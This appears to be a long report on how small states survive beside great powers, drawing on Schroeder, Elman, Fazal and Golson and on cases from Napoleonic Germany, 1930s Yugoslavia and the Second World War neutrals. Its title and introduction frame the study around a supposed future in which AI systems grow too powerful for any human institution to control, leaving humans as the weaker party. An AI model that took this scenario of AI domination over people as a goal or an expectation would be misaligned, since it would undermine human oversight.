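# How small states survive among great powers, and which of their strategies would be open to humans among AI powers

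## What makes a state small, and what decides whether it survives

A small state is the weaker party in an unequal relationship between states. It cannot change that relationship or secure itself by its own power. A great power is a state strong enough to threaten any other state and to shape the rules the others live under. Most states are small by all but the narrowest definitions. Since the late 1950s, scholars of international relations have asked how such states keep existing beside neighbours that could destroy them. Small states have tried staying out of the way, staying neutral, being useful, joining the strongest, keeping ties with rivals, finding a protector, deferring, binding the strong by rules, and making attack too damaging to the attacker. If AI systems became so capable that no human institution could defeat or compel them, humans would be the weaker party, and it would matter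 which of these strategies still worked.

### Material and relational definitions

The idea of the "small state" is about two centuries old. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, Prussia, Austria, France and Russia met regularly to settle European questions in what was known as the Concert of Europe, and small states were those without a seat. Later scholars wanted a measurable definition. David Vital's *The Inequality of States* (1967) covered countries of 10 to 15 million people if they were economically advanced and 20 to 30 million if they were not. Long's *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022) points out that the World Bank's Small States Forum uses a ceiling of 1.5 million but admits Jamaica, which has 2.9 million.

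Material definitions like these are easy to apply, and resources do limit what a government can do. Thorhallsson (2018), in *Studying small states*, explains that a small population makes it hard to field a large army with varied capabilities and leaves the economy dependent on foreign trade. But the dividing line between small and large is hard to justify. Wivel, Bailes and Archer (2014), in *Setting the scene*, see no reason why a country of 20 million should count as a great power and one of 18 million as a small state. They add that a state's rank in the world is a poor guide to the dangers it faces, which usually come from its neighbourhood and depend on history, religion, ideology and leaders.

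Two definitions from the late 1960s depend instead on what leaders believe. Robert Rothstein's *Alliances and Small Powers* (1968) defines a small power as a state that knows it cannot obtain security by its own capabilities and must rely on other states, institutions or processes, and that other states see the same way. Robert Keohane's review article *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) tests for influence rather than security. As *Security Strategies of Small States in a Changing World* (Vaicekauskaitė, 2017) paraphrases it, a state is small when its leaders believe that they could change little by themselves or with a few partners. Keohane called great powers "system-determining" and small states "system ineffectual". Both definitions capture beliefs that a census misses, but leaders can be wrong. A government that overrated its army would stop being small in Rothstein's sense without becoming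 any safer.

The definition at the start of this section follows Wivel and colleagues, who treat smallness as a feature of a state's relationship with other states. In their example, if the United States left NATO, the security of every other member would change radically, but if Denmark left, the consequences would fall mainly on Denmark. A state's status can also vary between relationships, so Romania is a small state in relation to Russia but a great power in relation to Moldova. Long further concludes that a small state's ties with a handful of much larger states matter more to it than the number of great powers in the world.

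A relational definition yields no fixed list of small states, which makes them harder to count. It is still the better choice for studying survival, because threats come from particular powers. It also does not depend on territory or population, so it can apply to a weaker party that is not a state.

### Anarchy, and why balancing gives little guidance

In this literature, anarchy means that no authority stands above states, not that there is disorder. A state under attack has no police to call, so it must provide its own security. Neorealism, the theory Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), explains how states behave by anarchy and the distribution of power among them. Its best-known prediction is that states will balance, which means arming or allying against the most powerful state or, in Stephen Walt's version, the most threatening one. The opposite is bandwagoning,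 which means aligning with the strong or threatening power for safety or for a share of its gains.

Balancing makes sense for a state strong enough to affect the balance of power. Suppose two blocs have strengths of 100 and 90. A middle power with a strength of 15 can decide which bloc is stronger. A state with a strength of 1 cannot, so it would bear the burdens of balancing without changing the outcome, and its choice of side may well determine who invades it first. Vaicekauskaitė reports the usual inference that bandwagoning can be more reasonable for states that add so little to a coalition.

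Walt argues that weak states would rather balance but may bandwagon when they are very weak, close to the threat and short of allies. Elman (1995), in *The Foreign Policies of Small States*, objected that no case could then refute the theory, because Walt can explain bandwagoning by a state's exposed position and balancing by its preference. Waltz is no clearer. He writes in one passage that small states must watch the great powers closely because they have less margin for error, and in another that the great powers pay them so little attention that domestic politics can shape their foreign policy more freely.

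### Elman's challenge

Despite this ambiguity, most scholars assumed that outside pressure explained the policies of small states better than those of great powers. Arnold Wolfers compared states to people in a burning house, who behave more alike as the danger grows. Robert Jervis argued that small states lack the "margin of time and error" that lets a great power survive its mistakes. On this view, only strong states have room to let domestic politics shape their policies.

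Elman tested whether domestic politics shaped policy in weak states. This was a hard test because theory expected domestic politics to matter least there. If it shaped policy even there, it had to be important everywhere. Elman used the case of the United States between the 1780s and 1848, when it was weak by European standards.

The Quasi War was an undeclared naval war between the United States and France from 1798 to 1800. The United States had no navy when the crisis began and an army of 3,500, so the balance of power favoured peace. But there were also reasons to fight. American leaders feared that Spain would hand Louisiana to France, some evidence suggests that President Adams hoped for British help, and many officials thought that war would not make trade any worse. Neorealism therefore supported both policies, and Elman used the Constitution to explain the timing of the war. Decisions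 on war needed the approval of both chambers of Congress, and before 1798 the Federalists, who favoured close ties with Britain, controlled the Senate but lacked the votes in the House.

The War of 1812 is even odder. Britain had about 300,000 soldiers and more than 700 ships, while the United States had about 11,000 hastily assembled troops and at most 20 ships. British restrictions on American trade were an old grievance and had been heavier in earlier years. New England's shipping suffered most from them, but New England did not support the war. The war's champions came from the South and the West, where expansion into Canada was appealing.

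Elman's evidence comes from only three wars, all fought by one country with an ocean between it and Europe. Elman did not claim to have refuted neorealism, and held that outside threats explain much about the institutions new states choose. But later work, like the American cases, points to the influence of domestic politics. Thorhallsson cites research by Sverrir Steinsson on the "cod wars", in which pressure at home led Iceland's leaders to start militarised fishing disputes with the United Kingdom, at considerable risk.

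These cases show that governments of small states have choices, including reckless ones. A small state can also leave an available strategy unused because its legislature is deadlocked or its voters will not accept it. But the cases do not show that outside pressure is weak. The United States and Iceland both survived their gambles, and a neorealist could reply that the effect of pressure shows in what happens to states that gamble and lose.

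### What a state can lose

"Survival" covers three things that a state can lose separately. The first is its existence as a distinct state. The second is control of its foreign policy, meaning its choice of allies, treaties and wars. The third is self-rule at home, meaning the power to make laws and pick a government without foreign direction.

The people of Melos, a Greek island that insisted on its independence from Athens in the fifth century BC, lost all three at once when the Athenians killed or enslaved them. More often, small states lose some and keep others. A protectorate typically runs its own domestic affairs while another state conducts its diplomacy. A satellite keeps its flag and embassies, but another state chooses its government. Long reports that Matthias Maass, who built a dataset of small states from 1648 to 2016, found that cooperation among the great powers in the Concert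 of Europe preserved more small states but reduced their autonomy.

The distinction also affects statistics on state death. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. This definition counts a protectorate as dead even if it keeps its own parliament and courts, but not a satellite that remains formally sovereign. The number of state deaths is therefore a poor measure of how many peoples went on governing themselves.

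Most strategies give up one of the three to keep another. A state that accepts a protector gives up some control over its foreign policy to keep its existence. A state that defers to a powerful neighbour does much the same, usually hoping the neighbour will leave its domestic institutions alone.

### An inequality for comparing strategies

Weakness does not settle a state's fate by itself. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, tested the causes of state death statistically and found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival. Something else must enter a great power's reckoning. The inequality below is this report's own device for keeping track of it, and no scholar cited here proposed it. A great power leaves a small state alone when

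G − F − O − R < V

Here G is the gain the great power expects from taking the state. Its losses would be F from fighting for the state, O from occupying it afterwards, and R from the reactions of rival powers. V is what the great power gets from the state if it stays independent, such as trade, transit or a quiet border.

In an invented example, a great power would gain 100 from conquering a small state but lose 30 to fighting, 25 to occupation and 20 to rivals' reactions. Conquest is then worth 25 to it. If the independent state is worth 15 to the great power, conquest is the better option by 10, and the small state has to close that gap. Each strategy does so by changing different terms.

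| Strategy | What the small state does | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Withdraws and keeps out of the quarrel | Lowers the gain |
| Neutrality | Declares that it will take no side in a war | Lowers the gain, since no rival can use its territory; raises its value when independent |
| Indispensability | Supplies something that conquest would spoil | Lowers the gain; raises its value when independent |
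| Bandwagoning | Aligns with the strongest power | Raises its value when independent |
| Hedging | Keeps ties with rival powers at once | Raises the cost of rivals' reactions |
| Shelter | Accepts a protector and pays with some autonomy | Raises the cost of rivals' reactions |
| Deference | Lets the great power set its foreign policy | Raises its value when independent |
| Binding | Ties the great power to rules and institutions | Raises the cost of others' reactions; raises its value when independent |
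| Costly resistance | Prepares to fight and to make occupation miserable | Raises the costs of fighting and occupation |

*The Grand Strategies of Small States* (Wivel, 2021) treats hiding and shelter-seeking as the two traditional, defensive strategies. Deference is the clearest example of how a strategy can make conquest less worthwhile. If a small state lets a great power direct its diplomacy, its value to that power when independent might rise from 15 to 40. Conquest is still worth 25, so the great power now gains more by leaving the state independent. The small state survives by giving up control of its foreign policy.

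One move can change several terms at once. Suppose the small state finds a protector, which raises the cost of rivals' reactions from 20 to 35. Conquest is now worth 10 against 15, so the state is safe. But if the protector is the great power's main rival and builds bases there, the territory becomes more worth seizing. If that raises the gain from 100 to 110, conquest is worth 20 and the state is in danger again.

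Geography can also make a strategy fail. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are significantly more likely to die than other states, because each rival fears that the other will seize the territory first and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. In the earlier example of the protected state without the bases, conquest was worth 10 to the great power and independence 15. Suppose the great power now believes there is a probability p that its rival will take the state if it is left independent, and that this outcome is worth −40 to the great power. The value of leaving the state independent becomes 15(1 − p) − 40p, or 15 − 55p. This falls below 10 once p exceeds one in eleven, so a ten per cent suspicion is enough to make conquest the better option, even though the small state has done nothing differently.

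Efremova (2019), in *Small States in Great Power Politics*, argues more hopefully that a buffer can soften the rivalry around it. This is possible if each rival fears the other's reaction to a seizure more than it fears the other seizing the territory first.

A great power's leaders act on their own estimates of all these quantities. They may misjudge them, and domestic pressure may push them into a war that their estimates do not justify. A great power can also demand less than the whole state. It can dictate a neighbour's foreign policy without a garrison, so a small state may be safe from conquest and still exposed to threats.

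### The states that are no longer there

Discussions of small states tend to focus on successes such as Switzerland and Singapore. This sample is biased because states that disappeared get less attention. Fazal's *State Death* reports that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Maass's data show that extinctions came in waves, first during the Napoleonic Wars and then during the unifications of Germany and Italy. If ten states declare neutrality and only two survive, studying only those two would suggest that neutrality works, so the eight that were invaded need to be counted too.

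Fazal found that conquest and occupation virtually stopped causing state death after 1945, and credits an American-backed norm against conquest, which could erode if American power or preferences changed. While the norm holds, even a small state with a poor strategy will probably survive, so survival since 1945 is weak evidence that a state's strategy worked. Cases from before 1945 are a harder test of these strategies.

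The older data also have problems. Long objects that many of the roughly 400 European units in Maass's count for 1648 were hardly states in the modern sense, and that such studies omit most polities outside Europe and the Americas until after the Second World War. Earlier research also left out groups that hold territory without recognition, such as Somaliland. Gleditsch, discussing a book by Lemke that includes these groups, notes that the sovereignty norm after 1945 seems to have lowered their death rate more than that of recognised states.

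Even when failures are counted, survival rates can mislead, because states choose strategies according to the danger they face. A remote country can hide and will probably survive whatever it does, while a country with an army massing on its border may bandwagon because it has no other option. Raw survival rates would then make hiding look more effective than it is, and bandwagoning less, so a fair comparison has to be between states that faced similar threats.

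## Hiding from a threat and trying to rise above it

Neorealists expect threatened states to balance. *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory*, a 1994 article by the historian Paul Schroeder, surveyed the European states system from 1648 to 1945 and concluded that balancing was uncommon. Most threatened states tried to protect themselves in other ways if they could. Many bandwagoned. Schroeder called the other two common responses hiding and transcending.

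Schroeder counts a state as hiding when it ignores a threat, declares neutrality in a general crisis, withdraws into isolation, or takes a purely defensive position until the danger passes. A state is also hiding when it asks another power for protection in return for friendship or diplomatic services, without promising to fight. Transcending means trying to get beyond the usual contest of power by seeking a consensus or formal agreement on rules and procedures that will end the threat and keep it from coming back.

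This definition of hiding is broad, which is one reason hiding looks so common. Savic and Shirkey (2017), in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, define it more narrowly as a government's deliberate inaction towards a threat that it has recognised but that has not yet become an attack. A government may choose to hide because it hopes the danger will pass, fears provoking the stronger state, or sees too many drawbacks in both balancing and bandwagoning.

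Inaction can be reasonable for a weak state. As Savic and Shirkey explain, balancing means accepting a definite loss now to avoid a larger but uncertain one later. Suppose rearming costs 10 and the chance of an attack is one in two. If rearming would reduce a strong state's losses in an attack by 40, it is worth 20 on average, and the state should rearm. A small state that would reduce its losses by only 5 would gain 2.5 on average, less than the 10 it spent, so it would do better not to rearm.

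### Appeals to law in the Holy Roman Empire

The Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of several hundred German territories under an elected emperor, with common courts and an assembly called the Diet. Many of its members were tiny and depended on imperial law for protection against Austria and Prussia.

In the 1780s Joseph II, Holy Roman Emperor and ruler of Austria, wanted to trade the Austrian Netherlands (much of present-day Belgium) to Bavaria's ruler in exchange for Bavaria. During the crisis of 1785, some of the smallest states appealed to law and tried to form a union of their own. They lacked the means to stop Austria or Prussia by force, as Elman, Elman and Schroeder note in *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995). Their plan is a clear example of transcending because it relied on rules that bound every member of the Empire.

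Prussia soon took over the idea. It founded the League of Princes with Hanover and Saxony in 1785, and smaller rulers such as the dukes of Brunswick and Saxe-Weimar joined. Its members pledged to preserve the Empire's existing order. Joseph gave up the exchange, partly because of the League and partly because Bavaria's heir had already refused to agree to it.

The small states had found a rule that one great power had its own reasons to enforce against another. Those reasons disappeared in 1792, when Austria and Prussia allied against revolutionary France, and the League ended.

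The Empire then abolished many of its weakest members. Under a treaty of 1801, France took the German lands west of the Rhine, and the princes who had ruled there were to receive land east of the river as compensation. France and Russia drafted a plan, which the Diet adopted in 1803. The plan abolished nearly all the territories ruled by bishops and abbots, and all but six of about fifty self-governing cities. These members had relied most on imperial law, and the Diet abolished them lawfully. Their land went to larger states, including Baden, which had joined the League in 1785. The Empire itself ended in 1806.

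### Hiding from France

Other German states tried to stay out of the wars with France. Prussia made peace with France in 1795, and the two powers agreed on a line behind which northern Germany would be neutral. Hesse-Kassel, a medium-sized state that had fought France until that year, then had about a decade of peace while French and Austrian armies fought in southern Germany and Italy. Its safety depended on France being busy elsewhere and on Prussia guaranteeing the line.

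Both supports failed in 1806, when France and Prussia went to war. Hesse-Kassel declared itself neutral again, but Napoleon did not want to leave a state with its own army so close to the French lines of communication. After France defeated Prussia, French troops occupied Hesse-Kassel, and Napoleon made it part of Westphalia, a new kingdom for his brother Jérôme.

Hamburg, Bremen and Lübeck were even less of a threat to France, and the settlement of 1803 had recognised their neutrality. But British goods entered the continent through their ports, and Napoleon was trying to ruin British trade. French troops occupied the three cities in 1806, and France annexed them at the end of 1810. Saxony, by contrast, fought beside Prussia in 1806, joined Napoleon after they lost, and kept its ruler.

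Hesse-Kassel and the three cities recovered their independence after a coalition of great powers drove the French out of Germany. The bishoprics and abbeys did not, mainly because Bavaria, Baden and other German states had absorbed most of them and then changed sides in time to be among the winners. So whether a vanished state came back depended largely on who held its land when the war ended.

### Yugoslavia, 1935 to 1941

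Yugoslavia's case shows in more detail how a government stops hiding. In the early 1930s Yugoslavia was an ally of France and belonged to the Little Entente, an alliance with Czechoslovakia and Romania against Hungarian claims on their territory. After King Alexander was assassinated in 1934, Prince Paul directed foreign policy as regent. In 1935 the prime minister, Milan Stojadinović, advised Paul that Yugoslavia should lie low and be "as wise as serpents and as harmless as doves" until France had chosen its course.

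In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which Germany had promised to keep free of soldiers, and France did nothing. Savic and Shirkey describe how Yugoslavia's prime minister, Stojadinović, then rejected a Czechoslovak proposal to turn the Little Entente into a general defence pact, signed a non-aggression pact with Italy, and told different governments different things. During the crisis over Czechoslovakia in 1938, he assured Prague that Yugoslavia would restrain Hungary, while German and Italian leaders reported that he had promised to stay neutral.

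This caution left Yugoslavia weaker. When Britain and France agreed to the partition of Czechoslovakia that autumn, Yugoslavia lost an ally that had supplied much of its military equipment. It slowed its rearmament, partly because it had nowhere to buy weapons and partly because it feared provoking Germany. In terms of the earlier inequality, Yugoslavia was lowering the cost of fighting it to look harmless.

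The fall of France in June 1940 removed the power that might have kept Germany occupied. Italy then invaded Greece and did badly, and Germany, preparing to help, moved troops into Romania and Bulgaria. Yugoslavia was now nearly surrounded. Germany asked it to join the Tripartite Pact, the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan, and offered the Greek port of Salonika and a guarantee of Yugoslavia's borders. The Yugoslav government haggled over the terms while secretly sending arms to the Greeks. Churchill compared Prince Paul, the regent, to a man in a cage with a tiger, trying not to annoy it as dinner-time approached. The government had intelligence that Germany planned to attack the Soviet Union in May, so playing for time made some sense.

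Yugoslavia joined the pact on 25 March 1941. Two days later officers overthrew the government, and on 6 April Germany invaded. The Yugoslav army surrendered within two weeks, and Germany and its allies divided the country. In less than six years Yugoslavia had gone from lying low to bargaining, then to joining the stronger side, and finally to fighting.

### When hiding works

Hiding is safest when the great power has no use for the territory. Poland could not hide in the 1930s because Germany wanted to regain the Polish Corridor, the strip of land that separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany. Hamburg had no aims of its own in the war, but its port mattered to Napoleon's campaign against British trade. A state can do little about this, because withdrawing from diplomacy does not remove its harbours, mines or roads.

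Withdrawal can even make a small state less safe. In the earlier numerical example, the great power valued conquest at 25 and the small state's independence at 15. If the small state cut off its trade and diplomacy, the value of its independence to the great power might fall to zero. It would then be safe only if conquest became worth less than nothing. Hiding therefore suits poor and remote countries better than rich and central ones.

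The state must also lie off the route to the great power's target. Yugoslavia had no quarrel with Germany that would have led to war by itself, but it bordered Greece, Germany's target. Hesse-Kassel had a similar problem in 1806. A war that the small state neither started nor could have foreseen can make such a position dangerous.

The last condition is that the great power has a more pressing target. Suppose it can fight only one campaign at a time, and would gain 10 from attacking the small state but 60 from attacking another country. It will attack the other country first, and the small state is safe while that campaign lasts. This is roughly what protected northern Germany after 1795. But the protection is temporary, and a quick victory elsewhere can end it suddenly, as the fall of France did for Yugoslavia.

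Great powers can also withdraw, and they can do so more safely than small states. Britain stood apart from most European quarrels in the second half of the nineteenth century, which the Elmans explain by its island position, navy and wealth. If the policy had failed, Britain could still have fought. A small state in hiding usually lacks the strength to do so, and it may have let its army and alliances decay to seem inoffensive.

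These conditions explain why states that try to hide so often have to change strategy. Once a great power demands transit for its troops or a signature on a treaty, the small state can no longer ignore the threat. It has to refuse, comply or bargain, and each of these is a different strategy. Savic and Shirkey argue that states facing a rising power are more likely to postpone balancing than to leave it to another state. Hiding is often a postponement of this kind. It helps if the danger passes or a protector grows stronger in the meantime, but it can leave the small state much worse off if the threatening state gains more from the delay.

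Transcending has a different weakness. Savic and Shirkey describe a commitment problem in which a rising state cannot reliably promise not to use its future strength. Even if it is sincere, it may later change its mind or its government. A common rule removes the threat only if someone can later hold the strong state to it. Prussia was willing to do so in 1785, but nobody was in 1803. Lasting institutions are one attempt to solve this problem.

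### Does hiding refute neorealism?

The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied to Schroeder in 1995, arguing that he had confused self-help with balancing. In neorealism, self-help means that states must look after their own security because nobody else will. Hiding, transcending and bandwagoning all fit that description. An exception would be a state that cared as much about other states' security as its own, and the Elmans found none in Schroeder's cases. The small German states turned to law in 1785 because they were weak and wanted to survive, which is how neorealists expect weak states to reason.

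The Elmans also defended Waltz, whose theory concerns the international system as a whole. They argued that it describes the pressures on states and the penalties for ignoring them but does not predict how each government will respond, so a state that fails to balance does not refute it. They added that Waltz expects balancing to go wrong when there are several great powers, since each may leave the work to the others. In a later debate about the same evidence, Waltz argued in *Evaluating Theories* (1997) that the ultimate test of a theory is how well it explains rather than how well it predicts.

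In a short, impatient reply, Schroeder argued that if every policy a state might adopt for its own safety confirms neorealism, no historical evidence could count against the theory. He said the Elmans had turned claims about the world into definitions. A state that preferred extinction to survival, or put other states first, would hardly be a state at all, so the absence of such states proves nothing. He borrowed the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's verdict on a bad theory, "not even wrong", and declared the discussion over.

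The Elmans are right that hiding is a form of self-help, but Schroeder's complaint matters more to anyone choosing a strategy. If self-help covers hiding from Germany, joining it and fighting it, then the advice to practise self-help is useless to a government in Belgrade.

The Yugoslav case also counts against part of the Elmans' argument. They wrote that Schroeder had given no evidence that domestic politics drove states' choices in the 1930s. Savic and Shirkey supply some evidence from Yugoslavia, where Serbs were strongly pro-French, while Croats and Slovenes were much less willing to take risks against Germany and Italy. The government feared that leaning too far towards either side could bring civil war, so it had a reason to stay neutral apart from the balance of power.

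Waltz's defence shifts the question from what states did to what happened to them. If the system punishes states that fail to respond to it, states that hid should have fared worse than states that balanced against the same threat. Schroeder's survey does not settle this, because it describes cases without comparing survival rates. Austria and Prussia fought Napoleon, lost badly and survived, while many smaller states that hid disappeared. But Austria and Prussia were also far larger, and we cannot know whether Hesse-Kassel would have done better by fighting in 1806.

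The finding that balancing was not the usual response has held up well. The Elmans called it important and accepted that it is a problem for Waltz's theory. They proposed amending the theory or limiting its scope until somebody produced a better one. In *Lakatos and Neorealism* (Elman and Elman 1997), they denied that neorealism as a whole depends on balancing being common.

It is harder to say how often states hid or transcended, because one state can use several strategies within a few months. Savic and Shirkey describe Poland as balancing against Germany, then bandwagoning in a limited way when it seized a piece of Czechoslovakia in 1938, then balancing again. They also classify Poland's suggestion that Germany turn its attention to the Soviet Union as transcending. That label is doubtful under Schroeder's definition, since the suggestion offered no common rule and would have passed the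 danger on to another country.

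## How neutrals bargained with Germany and the Allies in the Second World War

In 1939 the law of neutrality rested mainly on two of the 1907 Hague Conventions, one for war on land and one for war at sea. Worley lists their main articles in *How coherent were the European neutrals in the context of British diplomacy*. Neutral territory was inviolable, and in return the neutral state could not let either side move troops or supply convoys across its land, recruit there, or use its ports as naval bases. It also had to intern soldiers from either side who crossed its border.

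The rules on trade were much looser. A neutral government could not itself supply warships or munitions, but it did not have to stop private firms from selling arms, or anything else an army could use, to either side. If it restricted such sales, it had to restrict them equally for both. The conventions also protected private loans to countries at war, but not government loans. So it was legal for Swedish firms to sell ball bearings to Germany, but not for Sweden to carry German troops on its railways. Worley notes that every wartime neutral broke at least one of the Hague rules.

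### Fox on the power to refuse

The neutrals broke the rules mostly because one side or the other pressed them to. Annette Baker Fox's *The Power of Small States* (1959) uses diplomatic documents and interviews with public figures and scholars to study how the governments of Turkey, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Spain handled this pressure. Turkey, Sweden and Spain stayed out of the fighting, Germany occupied Norway in 1940, and Finland fought the Soviet Union twice.

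Fox treated a small state's power as mainly the power to refuse. Such a state could rarely make a great power do anything, but it could sometimes convince the great power's leaders that they would lose more than they gained by coercing it. This was easier when rival great powers each wanted something the small state had, or wanted to keep the other from getting it. It also helped if the small state was far from the main fighting, had scarce goods, and judged each side's aims correctly. Norway's leaders were preoccupied with British pressure and did not foresee the German attack. When the Soviet Union made its demands on Finland in 1939, no other great power was both willing and able to protect the Finns.

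Fox also found that these states did the opposite of balancing. They gave more favours to whichever side was winning, which added to its advantage, and withdrew them when its position weakened. Five cases are too few to show how much each condition mattered, and once a country has survived, it is easy to credit its government's persuasion. But the claim about favours can be checked against trade records.

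### Bargaining with two enemies at once

Golson (2011), in *The Economics of Neutrality*, compiled such records for Spain, Sweden and Switzerland and proposed a model of the bargain. Let X be a great power's net gain from invading, Z the value of the neutral's concessions, and Y the cost of a war to the neutral. The great power prefers concessions to war if Z is greater than X. The neutral prefers them if Z is less than Y. A bargain is therefore possible when

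X < Z < Y

This resembles the inequality in the first section, with X as the net worth of conquest and Z as the value of the state when independent. Golson adds an upper limit, since no government will pay more to avoid a war than the war would cost it. The model then brings in a second great power, at war with the first. If A is the value that the enemy gets from trading with the neutral, each great power leaves the neutral alone only when

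X + A < Z < Y

A neutral cannot always satisfy both sides. Suppose each side would gain 10 by invading, and counts half of what the neutral gives its enemy as a loss to itself. If the neutral gives each side the same amount, Z, then Z must be greater than 10 + Z/2, so it must give each more than 20. If each side counts four-fifths of its enemy's share as a loss, it must give each more than 50. If each counts all of it, no amount is enough, because the loss cancels whatever each side receives. The neutral is then safe only if each side would lose by invading.

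Secrecy helps neutrals because a government reacts only to the trade it knows about. Golson found that neutrals avoided written agreements and tolerated smuggling partly for this reason.

The model uses a single number for both the neutral's loss from a concession and the great power's gain. In practice these can differ widely. A neutral may lose very little by letting a train through while the great power gains a great deal, so there was often more room for a deal than the model implies.

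### Sweden

Before the war Germany accounted for nearly 20 per cent of Sweden's trade, Britain for 17.3 per cent and the United States for 12.8 per cent. Sweden negotiated trade agreements with both sides, and according to Golson it usually started with the side it thought stronger. In 1939 this was Britain. Under an agreement of 28 December, Sweden promised to keep its exports to Germany at or below their 1938 value, and promised orally to limit iron ore exports. Britain promised to let Swedish cargoes through its blockade more easily.

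In April 1940 Germany occupied Denmark and Norway and closed the Skagerrak, the strait that leads towards the North Sea. This cut Sweden's capacity to trade outside the German sphere by up to three-quarters. Sweden now depended on Germany for coal and other basic goods. On 8 July 1940, with France defeated and the fighting in Norway over, Sweden agreed to let Germany move soldiers to and from Norway on Swedish railways. Germany increased its deliveries of fuel as part of the same deals. In June 1941 Sweden also let a full German division cross from Norway to Finland for the attack on the Soviet Union. The Hague rules forbade both kinds of transit.

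Sweden could legally sell iron ore, and it sold it to Germany cheaply. A German industry study from the mid-1930s estimated that a ton of pig iron cost about 46 Reichsmarks to make from Swedish ore, including taxes, and 97 from German ore. Sweden held its price until 1945. Golson estimates that Germany could have saved up to 1.9 billion Reichsmarks over the war by using Swedish ore, but this assumes that the pre-war gap in costs never changed. Sweden supplied 41 per cent of Germany's iron ore in 1939, measured by iron content, and 27 per cent in 1941, when Germany also had the mines of the countries it had conquered. Once ore no longer went to the Allies, Sweden could have sent the German bloc about 73 per cent more, but it refused.

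Ball bearings were harder to replace. Aircraft, tanks and guns all needed them, and the Swedish company SKF made them in Sweden and through subsidiaries in Germany and Britain. Golson (2013) calculated in the thesis *German and British balance of payments with the European neutrals* that Swedish and Swedish-controlled factories supplied about 58 per cent of Germany's bearings and 31 per cent of Britain's. Direct exports from Sweden made up only about 10 per cent of German and 15 per cent of British supplies, and Golson thinks Sweden would have found it difficult to withhold the bearings made in the factories abroad. Golson assesses Sweden's leverage inconsistently, writing in one place that an embargo would probably have changed the course of the war and in another that it would only have slowed the war effort; the second claim fits these figures better.

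Sweden allowed Britain to carry ball bearings past the German blockade without Germany's consent. In January 1941 five Norwegian ships carried 18,800 tons of bearings, steel and machine tools to Britain. In a second attempt in 1942, only about 4,800 of some 19,000 tons arrived. Aircraft carried 46 tons of goods in 1942 and 448 tons in 1944. The Allies controlled Sweden's supply of petrol and released it in return for bearings. Golson's thesis also lists at least 24,000 tons carried by British motor gunboats over six return voyages in 1943 and 1944. Boats of that size could not have carried so much, so the thesis probably overstates the illicit trade of those two years.

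By 1943 Sweden was putting the Allies first again. Early that year the Allies had stopped Sweden's remaining overseas traffic in a dispute involving two Norwegian ships in Swedish ports. In August Sweden ended the regular transit of German soldiers. On 23 September it signed an agreement with Britain and the United States that limited iron ore exports to Germany to about 90 per cent of their 1938 level and reduced exports of ball bearings. Germany protested but accepted the new limits in January 1944, and retaliated by sending Sweden less fuel and food. The Allies kept up the pressure, and Sweden stopped exporting to Germany in October 1944.

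### Turkey

Turkey began by signing a treaty of alliance with Britain and France on 19 October 1939. Britain and France would help Turkey if a European power attacked it, and Turkey would help them if a European power's aggression led to a war in the Mediterranean. A protocol exempted Turkey from any action that might bring it into conflict with the Soviet Union. Turkey also obtained loans and credit for arms.

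Italy's entry into the war in June 1940 brought fighting to the Mediterranean, the situation the treaty covered. But France was collapsing, and Turkey invoked the protocol to stay out. A year later, German troops were in Bulgaria and Greece. On 18 June 1941, four days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Turkey signed a treaty of friendship with Germany while keeping its treaty with Britain.

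Turkey's main bargaining asset was chrome, which German industry needed for hard steel. In January 1940 Turkey agreed to sell its chrome to Britain and France. When German negotiators asked for chrome in 1941, Turkey said it could not deliver any until that contract ended in January 1943, then promised up to 90,000 tons in 1943 in exchange for military equipment. The Allies also kept buying chrome, partly to keep it out of German hands. Turkey thus gained a new source of weapons without breaking its contract with Britain.

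Turkey stalled in a similar way when the Allies wanted it to fight. Churchill pressed President İsmet İnönü to join the war at meetings in January and December 1943. İnönü asked first for more arms than the Allies could deliver in time, rather than refusing outright. Turkish leaders feared German bombing and worried that Soviet troops might arrive as liberators and stay.

The Allies lost patience in 1944 and threatened economic measures. Turkey stopped selling chrome to Germany in April and broke off relations in August. It declared war on 23 February 1945, just before the deadline for states that wanted a seat at the founding conference of the United Nations. Worley calls Turkey's entry into the war a token gesture. By then Turkey had much more reason to fear the Soviet Union than Germany, and needed friends in the West.

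### Switzerland, Spain and Portugal

Germany and Italy almost completely surrounded Switzerland from June 1940. The Swiss needed German coal, and Germany needed Swiss machinery, precision goods and money. The two countries settled most of their trade through a clearing account, in which each government collected payments from its own importers and used them to pay its own exporters. Switzerland let Germany buy more through this account than Germany paid for. In a later column for VoxEU, an economics website, Golson put the German debt in 1945 at nearly 10.7 per cent of Swiss GDP. The debt was government credit, which the Hague rules did not protect.

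The Swiss National Bank also bought about 1.2 billion francs' worth of gold from Germany. Germany used the francs to buy goods from other neutral countries that were wary of taking German gold directly. Much of the gold came from the central banks of occupied countries, and some from people the Nazis had murdered.

Switzerland let German coal and other goods cross the Alps by rail to Italy. From July 1940, the Swiss army's commander, General Henri Guisan, moved much of the army into a fortified zone in the mountains known as the redoubt. This would have left most Swiss cities open to an invader, but the army could have fought on in the Alps and blown up the rail tunnels. An invasion might therefore have destroyed the route Germany was already using.

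Golson (2014), in *Swiss Trade with the Allies and the Axis Powers*, found that Germany sent Switzerland more goods than it received and paid higher prices for Swiss goods, so the terms of ordinary trade were less one-sided than the credit suggests.

Spain and Portugal sold wolfram, the ore of tungsten, a metal that hardens steel for machine tools and armour-piercing shells. Germany could get little of it elsewhere. Britain and the United States bought large amounts at inflated prices to keep it from Germany, so Spain and Portugal profited from the rivalry.

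Spain's leader, Francisco Franco, sympathised with Germany and considered joining the war in 1940, but asked for food, arms and French colonies in return. Spain depended on oil that had to pass the Allied blockade. When the Allies stopped the oil in early 1944, Spain agreed to cut its wolfram sales to Germany to a small quantity. Portugal banned wolfram exports altogether in June. It had already let Britain use bases in the Azores in 1943, and it let Britain run up a debt that reached 28.6 per cent of Portuguese GDP by the end of the war.

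Promises could also serve as concessions. Spain promised Germany 100,000 workers but always had fewer than 10,000 there. Switzerland promised thousands but let only 1,800 go. Golson argues in the VoxEU column that the promises themselves helped dissuade Germany from invading.

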